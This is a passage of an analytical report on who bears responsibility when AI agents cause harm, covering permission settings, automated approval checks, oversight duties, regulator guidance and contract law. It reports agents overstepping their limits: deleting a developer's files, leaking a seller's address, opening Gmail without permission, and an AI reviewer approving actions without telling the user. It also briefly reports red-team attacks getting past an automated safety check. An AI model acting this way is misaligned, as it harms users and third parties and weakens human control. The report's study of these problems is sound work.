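| Loss | Does the $500 cap bound it? | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases on the card | Yes, at $500 if the card doesn't refill | The cap itself |
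| Instalments still owing when the card is empty | No | No subscriptions, rentals or credit |
| A leaked home address | No | Delivery to a collection point, or no access to the address |
| A defamatory review | No | Permission to draft but not to post |

Some experienced users already set limits like those in the last two rows. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, has configured Claude Code's automated check not to approve messages to other people (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). If Robb had been able to set the same rule, he would have seen the message with his address before the buyer did. But he would also have had to approve every message in the haggling, the chore he wanted to avoid.

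### People seldom commit to a firm rule

Yan's experiment, in which people who do not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day, also tested whether users set useful limits when given the chance. Before the day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

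The limits gave less protection than individual approval. These participants let through 148 of the 245 actions that overstepped, or 60%, compared with 40% among those who set no rules and decided on each action separately. The participants with rules did worse mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about an action that overstepped, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

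"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the question was crude. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride that was part of the task, and the 16 "never" rules did block 11 useful actions along with 31 that overstepped. It is harder to explain why only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. The agent didn't need to read any that day, so the rule wouldn't have blocked anything useful, though participants couldn't have known that in advance.

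Yan cannot tell why people who had set rules approved more when asked. Writing a policy may have made them feel they had already dealt with the matter, but the experiment didn't test that. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so an operator's confidence in her settings is weak evidence that they work.

Narrower rules would probably help. Yan proposes that software detect when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer to allow future messages to that person without asking, while still asking about strangers. A shopper could likewise allow spending of up to $50 at three named shops, which is much easier to commit to than a rule about all spending.

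A firm rule also needs reliable enforcement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and separates those that use ordinary code to apply a rule the same way every time from those that use an AI model to judge each case. Enforcement is weakest when it depends only on the agent following the rule, as with Yue's instruction to confirm before acting. Yan tested an AI model that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as "delete" or "spend", and found that a "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

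### Who controls what

An operator can set only the limits that the product offers. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which uses a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking permission, although ordinary ChatGPT had to ask. Claude Cowork kept access to a folder in old sessions, and they found no way to revoke it permanently except through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app.

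The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but an AI reviewer sometimes gave the approval without telling the user. In one test, it let Claude create an email draft on the grounds that the request implied permission. The only way for a user to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was clearer, because automated review was off by default and had a visible switch, but the switch covered every tool in a session at once. Companies change these products often, so they may have fixed some of these faults.

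Anthropic's biggest change since then has been to make automated review the default. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October, it said most other Claude apps would follow a week later. The automated review blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts come back.

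Users can still switch modes with a keystroke, and anyone who had set a different default kept it. But Anthropic decides how the check treats their other settings. Auto mode ignores a user's standing permissions if they are broad enough to let the agent run any code, and the check is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

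These are good rules, and the change probably makes most users safer. But while a dangerous command ran under the old default because the operator had clicked "allow", it can now run because Anthropic's model didn't block it, and she may never see it. Anthropic's consumer terms make her responsible for the action in both cases.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. That is reasonable advice for an engineer who knows she is about to alter a customer database, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know the stakes are high, like the developer whose agent deleted his working files.

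The provider is also the only party that can repair the check for everyone. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Subscribers would not have known that this repair was needed.

The table sets out who controls each part of a product like Claude Code.

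| | Provider | Consumer | Firm with security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Trains the model | Writes instructions | Writes instructions and standard procedures for all staff |
| Updates | Decides what changes and when | Receives them | Receives them, sometimes with notice |
| Default settings | Chooses them | Can change her own | Can fix one default for everybody |
| Automated checks | Builds and repairs them | Can switch modes and add some rules | Can add rules and run a separate check of its own |
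| Permissions | Decides which options exist | Picks from the options | Also restricts accounts and networks outside the product |
| Task | Prohibits some uses | Chooses it | Chooses it, and can ban tasks for staff |
| Logs | Decides what the product records | Reads what the product shows her | Collects and searches records from many users |

The consumer fully controls only the task. She shares control of permissions and defaults with the provider and has almost no say over updates. A disclaimer based on her control is therefore most convincing when the harm came from the task she set, and least convincing when it came from an update.

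### A security team and a settings page

Firms have far more tools available. Vorwerck describes three Anthropic customers that add their own controls to the product. Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, routes its agents' connections to other software through a system that inspects prompts and restricts what each tool can do. Garner Health collects data on how its 550 employees use agents. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents.

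Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, had begun building his own automated check before Anthropic released one. A small model approved the nine-tenths of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Such a check is close to what an operator with 1,440 actions an hour needs, but it took a staff software engineer to build.

Vorwerck writes for Anthropic and chose satisfied customers, so these firms are probably better organised than most. They still check sensitive work by hand. When he works on live systems, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off and verifies each step. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. He can accept that responsibility because he knows which steps could be catastrophic and has the time and training to examine them.

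A firm can also divide the work of oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues suggest that in a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual outputs, a system designer might study results over weeks, and a compliance officer might enforce legal and contractual duties. The translator would have to do all three jobs herself between translations, and she cannot redesign the model.

Disclaimers rarely reflect this difference. OpenAI's section 14 applies the same duty of appropriate oversight to a bank's engineering department and to someone planning a holiday. A duty to set limits in advance is fair for the bank. The holidaymaker can reasonably choose a low-limit card and decline to connect her main inbox, but expecting her to monitor an agent's network traffic makes little sense.

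### The argument from earlier choices

If limits can replace constant watching, an operator's responsibility could depend on how well she set them. Baum and colleagues defend this view, which they call anticipatory oversight, in three steps. First, people have duties to guard against certain harms because of their roles, as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against injuries in the operating theatre. The translator has such a duty towards the manuscripts in her care. Second, the limits she sets for her agent put that duty into a form the software can follow. Third, when an agent does the work, guarding against harm consists of setting those limits, inspecting the results and revising the limits.

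If all three steps hold, her responsibility for a leak should depend on whether her limits suited her role and whether she inspected the results often enough for the risk, not on whether she could have caught that particular email. This standard doesn't require her to read everything, which would be impossible, but it is still definite enough that she can meet it or fail it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which holds only if the limits bind the agent. Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the software. The operator must be able to express her reasons, including exceptions, rather than a flat list of rules. She must be able to compare the agent's actions with those reasons, both individually and in bulk. And her corrections must take effect promptly and reliably. For example, the translator might write that manuscripts are confidential except to the editor who commissioned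 them. If she finds in a weekly review that the agent has treated a publicist as an editor, she can fix the rule before the next request.

An employer who wants real oversight also has to give the operator time for it. Otherwise the limits exist only on paper. Baum and colleagues warn that a written policy and scheduled inspections can create the appearance of control without changing what the agent does.

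They judge that current agents don't properly meet the three conditions, and conclude that where effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those conditions, people should put off using it until they are met. This makes it awkward to defend a disclaimer on these grounds, because the argument makes operators responsible for their earlier choices but also implies that, for high-risk work, the responsible choice today would often be not to run the agent. Providers who advertise agents for such work can hardly use the argument to hold operators responsible while ignoring that implication.

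### Harms that nobody foresaw

Suppose the translator did everything well, and the novel leaked in a way that no earlier use of the agent had suggested. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say she doesn't have to answer for the leak. In his view, a person answers for a harm only if she had the opportunity in that situation to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody can respond to a danger she couldn't have foreseen.

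Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that her earlier chance to take precautions is enough for her to still owe the novelist an explanation, because taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak.

How far an operator's responsibility for foreseeable harm extends depends on how broadly the harm is described. Any translator who uses an agent can foresee that a client's manuscript might leak. But if the harm is described only as "something goes wrong", everybody can foresee it, and every operator would be answerable for anything. Baum and colleagues prevent this by tying the duty to a role. If the agent crashed a stranger's website while looking up a word, the translator could reply that guarding against such things was never part of her job.

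Setting limits in advance doesn't remove luck. Two translators could write identical limits, and only one might have a client who asks for "the document" at the wrong moment. Baum and colleagues accept this as part of occupying a role, and say that luck should affect neither translator's duty to explain. That result is tolerable when the duty is to explain, but it would be much harsher if the unlucky translator also had to pay. Baum and colleagues leave that question open, so their argument can't justify a term like Docker's, which treats even unforeseeable actions as the customer's own.

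Some limits do protect against surprises. The developer who lost his working files could hardly have foreseen that his agent would follow pointers out of a test folder. But if the agent's account had had read-only access to the originals, the deletion would have failed, whatever had caused it. Like a spending cap, this limit blocks an outcome, so the operator needs to know only which losses to prevent. A written instruction such as "leave the originals alone", by contrast, depends on the agent recognising, at each step, that it is about to change one.

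It is fair to expect operators to set limits like these where the product offers them and the stakes are obvious. But such limits don't exist for every harm, because some harms come through the action the agent is there to take. Muse had to send messages to sell Robb's keyboard, and a buyer who collects an item needs the address. Robb could have kept his address from the agent and arranged the collection himself, but he would then have been doing much of the selling.

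## What have regulators said about responsibility for agents?

Regulators mostly agree that a business is responsible for what its AI agents do. They have said less about whether its staff can oversee those agents well enough. The EU has gone furthest, with a law that requires companies building certain AI systems to design them for human oversight. Consumers who run agents at home have almost no duties to any regulator.

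Much of what regulators have published about agents is guidance. A regulator can't fine a firm just for ignoring guidance, but the guidance shows how the regulator interprets the laws it can enforce.

### Agents as employees

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, is for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by answering questions or processing refunds. It says a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

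The binding rules are in consumer legislation, and the guidance creates no new offences. A business that breaks the rules could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

The comparison with employees resembles Docker's clause, which makes customers responsible for an agent's actions as if they had performed them directly, but it protects different people. Under the CMA's approach, a shopper can hold the shop responsible for refusing her refund even if she has no idea whose software made the decision. Docker's clause protects the software supplier from claims by the shop. A shop that owed its customers money for an agent's mistakes could still recover the money from the supplier if their contract allowed it.

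The CMA advises businesses to consider consumer law when they buy an agent, and to use its guidance in discussions with the supplier. It doesn't discuss how a shop and its supplier should divide the cost. A supermarket chain can use the guidance to negotiate better terms, but a small shop that signs up online usually has to accept the standard ones.

Treating an agent like an employee is less helpful for deciding how to supervise it. A clerk who misunderstands the returns policy affects only the customers he serves, while an agent can make the same mistake with every customer. The CMA partly recognises this, since it wants businesses to fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

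It also tells businesses to have "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions, but doesn't say how many decisions one person can check. If an online shop's agent handles 600 refund requests a day, checking them all at two minutes each would take 20 hours.

The CMA's own example about refunds is less demanding. Someone with appropriate experience should "regularly review" exchanges with customers, which seems to allow checking a sample. A sample of 30 requests a day would take an hour. If the agent wrongly refuses one request in 100, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is:

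after one day: 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

after five days: 1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%

A reviewer who recognises the mistake when she sees it will therefore probably discover the fault within a week. By then the agent will have wrongly refused about 30 customers, but the shop can still find and pay them. Sampling works for refunds because a refusal is easy to reverse. It would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends out confidential documents.

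### Dividing the work between companies

The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO. In the DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026), the four regulators agree that existing UK law applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. The paper states that it does not set policy.

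The paper also considers what the companies behind an agent could do to make it easier to supervise, which the CMA's guidance hardly mentions. It describes a "many hands problem", in which several companies each control part of a system and accountability is split between them. It suggests tasks for three of these companies. The table shows how those tasks would apply when a letting agency buys an agent to deal with tenants.

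| Company | What the DRCF suggests it may do | In the letting agency's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which makes the underlying AI model | Build tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown | Let other companies' software record and interrupt the model's work |
| System provider, which turns the model into a product | Adapt those tools to the risks of a particular use | Hold every tenancy agreement until a person has approved it |
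| Deployer, which puts the product to use | Oversee the system and report problems while it runs | Read the agreements and report faults |

The deployer's work depends on the other two companies. If the product cannot hold an agreement for review, the agency's staff can read it only after the tenant has received it. A disclaimer like Docker's makes the deployer responsible without promising that the other two companies have done their work.

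The paper doesn't require companies to do these tasks either, since it says only that they "may" do them. Some of the businesses and other groups that the DRCF consulted asked regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop models and agents, including any responsibility for fraud.

The four regulators acknowledge limits on human attention more openly than the CMA does in its guidance. They warn of "consent fatigue", in which users tire of reading an agent's requests and start to agree automatically. They also point out that an agent can compare products, accept a contract and pay almost at once, so the buyer never experiences these as separate decisions.

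Their remedy is to define the points at which an agent must ask for permission, for example before it hands over payment details, and to restrict which data it can access. Fewer and better-placed prompts would leave people more time for each one. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that the prompts would still have to be informative.

Industry respondents told the DRCF that monitoring every step is impractical when several agents work together. They suggested that oversight focus on outputs and outcomes, in proportion to the risk. This approach would suit the refund agent, but not one that handles unpublished manuscripts.

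The paper also proposes "transparency agents", which would monitor dealings between other agents and keep an audit trail. Software could read far more than a person can, but it isn't always reliable, as METR's investigators found.

In March, the DRCF thought most agents in use needed close supervision and could handle only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Agents have advanced since then, and Anthropic has made automated review the default in Claude Code. Rules that assume a person approves each step could become outdated as quickly as the DRCF's assessment did.

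### Personal data and good records

Data protection law applies to any organisation whose agents handle information about people. In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO says organisations are responsible for complying with that law when they develop, deploy or integrate an agent. This makes developers responsible as well as the businesses that use their products.

An organisation's exact duties depend on whether it is a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, or a "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The ICO lists working out these roles among the new risks that agents bring.

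When the translator's agent sorts her clients' mail, she decides the purpose, so she is probably the controller. If the provider also used the mail to improve its model, the provider might be the controller for that use. UK data protection law doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so she would have no controller duties if the agent sorted her family's holiday emails.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the same report, accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over how agents behave, but says they still control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. Baum and colleagues make a similar argument about earlier choices, but the ICO applies it to developers as well as deployers. A provider that released an agent knowing it sometimes ignored instructions could hardly claim it had no choice.

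The ICO also doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may need other agents to do it. It is concerned that when people supervise less, mistakes last longer before anyone notices and corrects them.

Organisations must still comply with the law when they use AI agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

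The ICO is deciding what compliance should involve. On 8 October 2026, it opened a call for evidence, which Rijo (2026) describes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The call document, which is not binding, sets out how the ICO currently interprets the law on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. The ICO asks developers and deployers to show how they handle each one.

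Some of the requests concern basic oversight tools: tamper-evident logs, detailed identification for each agent, and isolation between sessions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

An operator who reviews her agent's work afterwards needs to know whether anyone has altered the log, and a tamper-evident log lets her check. Identifying agents helps a firm establish which of them did something. Isolating sessions should keep information from one customer's task out of another's.

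Operators usually can't add these features to a product they buy. If the ICO comes to expect them, firms will have to choose providers that supply them, which will give providers a commercial reason to do so. This pressure is only indirect, and it works best when the buyers are large.

The evidence will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO (2026) said in its response to the government that it would work on the code and on separate guidance for agents in 2026/27. On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

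### When human approval doesn't count

One set of binding UK rules, in force since 5 February 2026, depends on whether a person has really taken part in a decision. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rules replaced a general ban on important automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system of safeguards.

According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let her contest it, and let her ask for a human to intervene.

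An organisation can therefore avoid these duties by having a person approve each decision, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. In recruitment, the ICO found that many organisations claiming to have human review applied it inconsistently or superficially, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Many hiring processes also included automated decisions that applicants didn't know about. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence of inconsistent human involvement.

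The DRCF's paper calls for reviewers who are "genuinely capable of oversight and intervention". If an agent rejects 300 job applicants and a recruiter has an hour to confirm its decisions, she has 12 seconds for each, barely enough time to open a CV. Her approval would probably not be meaningful by that standard, and the employer would then owe the applicants the safeguards for automated decisions.

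A term like Docker's makes the employer responsible for the agent whether or not anybody could have supervised it, while data protection law gives the employer extra duties to applicants when nobody properly supervised it. These duties give the employer a reason to hire more reviewers, or to admit that the process is automated and handle appeals properly.

The ICO consulted on draft guidance about these rules between 31 March and 29 May (ICO, 2026). Clear examples of superficial review would help employers, who need to know whether 12 seconds is too short for a review before they design the job.

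These rules cover only significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. They wouldn't help a user whose agent booked 40 hotel rooms, or a developer whose agent deleted his files.

### Senior managers in financial firms

The FCA has no rules specifically for agents, or for AI in general. A financial firm whose agent sets prices or gives advice must follow existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm.

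Unlike most other regulation, financial regulation makes named individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager is responsible for particular parts of the firm. If the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the FCA can take action against her personally. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 explains that this regime covers firms' use of AI.

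Suppose a bank employee has to check 500 decisions a lending agent makes each day, and she misses one that harms a customer. Her employer may well blame her because she was closest to the failure. The FCA could instead ask the senior manager why one person had 500 decisions to check, and whether anyone had tested that this was possible. In the Tempe crash, the same approach would have focused attention on whoever removed the second driver from Uber's cars.

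The regime also avoids the main weakness of the disclaimers, because what counts as "reasonable steps" depends on what the manager could have done. A manager who tested the agent, limited the loans it could approve and gave reviewers enough time would have a good defence even if something went wrong. OpenAI's section 14 gives users no such defence, however well they supervised their agents.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for more specific, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes. For agents, this guidance would be most useful if it explained what counts as reasonable steps when no one can read everything an agent does. Managers could then decide, before an accident happens, how many agents each employee should supervise.

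### The EU requires providers to build in oversight

The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

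These requirements largely overlap with the tests of seeing, understanding and stopping, but they are less clear about volume. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may supervise. However, Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a product that overwhelms its supervisors might not comply.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. That awareness helps, but the recruiter with 12 seconds for each applicant also needs more time.

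Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep any system logs under their control for at least six months.

The two articles divide responsibility much as the Paris appeal court did in the Air France case. An AI provider that leaves out a working stop control would be in a position like Airbus's, and an employer that assigns an untrained reviewer would be in one like Air France's.

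These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which is their main limitation. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on what it is for. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks in these areas are exempt. An agent for sorting email or writing software would not usually count as high-risk, even though it could delete a company's database.

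Suppose a company buys a general-purpose agent for ordinary office work and uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then be responsible for meeting the design requirements in Article 14, although it can't redesign the agent.

The original provider would normally have to help the customer with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the provider's documentation could therefore leave the customer with duties it has no practical way to meet. That customer would do better to buy a product designed for recruitment, whose provider has accepted those duties.

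Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, and until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Businesses should check whether the delay has become law before relying on either date.

### Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. It divides responsibilities among developers, suppliers, the organisations that deploy agents, and their users.

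The framework notes that people may trust an agent too much once it has performed well. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and advises organisations to check regularly whether their oversight works.

That last recommendation is especially practical, because employers can't tell from approval records alone whether reviewers notice dangerous requests. An employer could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its test, and count how many reviewers refuse it. If most approve it, the employer should change the system rather than discipline the staff.

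FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its December 2025 annual regulatory report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to involve people, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict what agents can do. These suggestions were for brokerage firms rather than AI providers, and they added no requirements to FINRA's existing rules, which bind its members.

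The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, has acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

The same reasoning could apply to a provider that advertises an agent as able to work unattended while its terms tell the user to check everything. The UK regulators similarly warn in the DRCF's paper that misleading statements about what a system can do may break consumer law. Enforcing the law this way would hold providers responsible for their advertising, but wouldn't by itself require them to build better controls.

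### People who run agents at home

Most of these rules concern businesses. The next table compares what they require of different people who run agents.

| Who runs the agent | Binding rules | What guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer in the UK booking a holiday | No general duty to supervise the agent | Nothing specific |
| A self-employed translator in the UK sorting clients' mail | Data protection law | Limit the agent's access to the personal data it needs |
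| A UK shop processing refunds | Consumer and data protection law | Test the agent, review its decisions and fix faults quickly |
| A UK bank deciding on loans | The same laws, plus the Consumer Duty, senior managers' accountability and safeguards for automated decisions | Keep records that explain decisions, and involve people who can genuinely intervene |
| An EU employer ranking job applicants | Article 26 of the AI Act, once it applies, alongside data protection law | |

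Consumers must still obey the general law, so someone who uses an agent to defraud a seller has no special protection. But UK regulators mainly treat consumers as people to protect. According to the DRCF's paper, companies that supply agents to consumers must meet minimum standards of quality and use fair contract terms.

The provider's contract therefore sets almost all the detailed duties of a consumer who runs an agent, such as reviewing its messages and monitoring its purchases. Aviation regulators assess whether pilots can perform their duties before licensing them, but no regulator has assessed whether an ordinary person could perform the duties in these contracts.

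The ICO comes closest to addressing whether operators can oversee the agents they are responsible for. It says members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply and update controls on an agent without help. It adds that they may be unable to deal with problems when the agent works too fast or its task is too complex to understand. The ICO concludes that suppliers are responsible for good governance before they sell an agent, and for making sure it suits their customers and those customers' tasks.

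This is an early view in a report on future technology, so a consumer can't rely on it to recover money. It would have more force if regulators required evidence. Before a provider sells an agent that depends on approval prompts, regulators could require it to show how many dangerous requests ordinary users refuse. Anthropic has already measured this with paid testers, so the requirement would be realistic. If users approved most of the dangerous requests, the provider would have to add other safeguards before claiming the product was suitable for them.

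## Do these disclaimers hold up in law?

No regulator yet makes providers prove that ordinary users can supervise an agent, so an operator who thinks a disclaimer is unfair has to challenge it in court. A disclaimer can divide a loss only between the parties who agreed to it, so anyone else who is harmed can still sue either of them.

### One deletion, three claims

Suppose a freelance web designer asks an AI agent to delete old backups from a client's server. The client's sister keeps her family history research on the same server, and the agent deletes that too. A data recovery firm charges her $8,000 to restore it. She has no contract with the designer or the agent's provider.

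The sister can sue the designer for negligence. According to Solicitors Journal, she would generally have to show that he owed her a duty of care, failed to act with reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. A court would probably ask whether he checked what else was on the server and restricted the agent to the backup folder. The provider's terms may make him responsible for everything the agent does, but he made that promise to the provider, so the sister still has to prove that he was careless.

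She can also sue the provider, whose disclaimer doesn't bind her, for example if a badly tested update made the agent ignore folder restrictions.

If the designer has to pay her, he may try to recover the money from the provider. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns businesses that most technology contracts exclude liability for lost data and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees paid. Under a cap like Anthropic's, he could recover at most $120 on a $20 plan.

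If the sister instead sues the provider and wins $8,000, and the provider spends $12,000 on its defence, an indemnity like Anthropic's would let the provider claim $20,000 from the designer.

The table shows who ends up paying in each case. The only legal costs it includes are the provider's $12,000 when the sister sues the provider.

| What happens | Designer pays | Provider pays | Sister bears |
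|---|---|---|---|
| She wins against the designer, and the provider's exclusion holds | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| She wins against the designer, and a court rejects the exclusion but upholds the cap | $7,880 | $120 | $0 |
| She wins against the provider, and the indemnity holds | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| She wins against the provider, and a court rejects the indemnity | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| She can't prove that anyone was at fault, and sues nobody | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |

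The designer does worst when the sister sues the provider, and he may have no control over that lawsuit. But an indemnity protects the provider only to the extent that the operator can pay. If the designer is bankrupt, the provider has to pay the $20,000 itself.

The sister's chances depend heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Anyone can foresee that an agent told to delete files might delete the wrong ones, so the sister has a reasonable case against someone. The taskforce adds that companies developing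 general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of them, so the designer would be easier to hold liable.

### Consumers can challenge unfair terms

A consumer who runs an agent has more protection against her provider than the designer does. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a term unenforceable against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms applies nearly the same test to terms the consumer did not negotiate, and judges in the EU must check for unfairness even if the consumer doesn't raise it. Both laws give examples of terms that may be unfair, including terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly.

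The user whose agent reserved 40 hotel rooms would have a good argument under this test, because the terms cap what the provider owes her but not what she owes the provider. The provider could reply that she chose a cheap service and knew that agents make mistakes. A court would also consider how clearly the terms explained the risk, so a limit that she saw when she connected her credit card would be easier to defend than one in the middle of a long document.

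The Consumer Rights Act also sets some minimum standards that a business cannot exclude. Digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and match its description, and a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill. A provider therefore can't simply sell a British consumer an agent "as is". The consumer has some protection whether an agent counts as digital content or a service, which lawyers could argue over.

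Another rule in the Act closely fits cases where an agent deletes data. If digital content damages a consumer's device or her other digital content, and the business could have prevented the damage with reasonable care, the business must repair the damage or compensate her. The rule can apply even if the product was free. It would help a user whose agent deleted her own photographs, but not the sister, who has no contract with the provider.

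To win the case, a user who defeats a disclaimer must still show that the provider broke the contract or was careless. She may struggle to do that if the agent made a kind of mistake that even a careful provider couldn't have prevented.

### Businesses have less protection

The designer is not a consumer under the UK Act, because he uses the agent mainly for work. Neither is the translator when her agent sorts her clients' mail, even if she bought the same $20 plan as someone organising a holiday.

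Both could rely on the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, which still covers contracts between businesses in the UK. A business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude or cap liability for other negligence only if it can prove that the term is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere without the term, and, for a cap, whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. A freelancer who had to accept standard terms has a much better case than a bank whose lawyers negotiated them.

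The reasonableness test mostly doesn't apply to a business customer's promise to cover claims by third parties, so a court could enforce the indemnity even if it refused to enforce the cap. The Act also generally doesn't apply to a contract governed by foreign law, unless the supplier chose that law to avoid the Act. A British freelancer who accepts an American company's terms may therefore have no protection under the Act.

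The EU's unfair-terms directive covers only consumers. Some countries go further, including Germany, where courts can also strike out unfair standard terms between businesses.

Large customers can negotiate instead. Clifford Chance suggests asking the supplier for higher liability caps, broader indemnities, and rights to audit the agent and get explanations of what it did. It accepts that this may be impossible for off-the-shelf products. For most small businesses, a separate backup of the server would help more than a legal argument about the contract.

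### What American courts can refuse to enforce

The United States has no direct equivalent of these laws, so operators mostly rely on state contract law. The main doctrine is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a term if the bargaining was unfair, for example because one side had no real choice, and the term itself is too harsh. California courts require some degree of both, but they accept less evidence of unfair bargaining when the term is very harsh.

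The hotel user could easily show that she had no chance to negotiate. She would find it harder to show that the cap was too harsh, because American courts often uphold liability limits in software contracts. They are especially reluctant to release businesses from such limits, because they expect businesses to read what they sign.

The translator might have a better chance of challenging the indemnity. California courts generally don't read a broadly worded indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence unless the clause explicitly covers it. If a provider shipped a careless update that broke her approval prompt, she could argue that she never agreed to pay for that mistake. California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care.

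These rules help operators most when the provider did something badly wrong, and much less when a reasonably well-made agent made a bad decision.

### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, and it explicitly includes software. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

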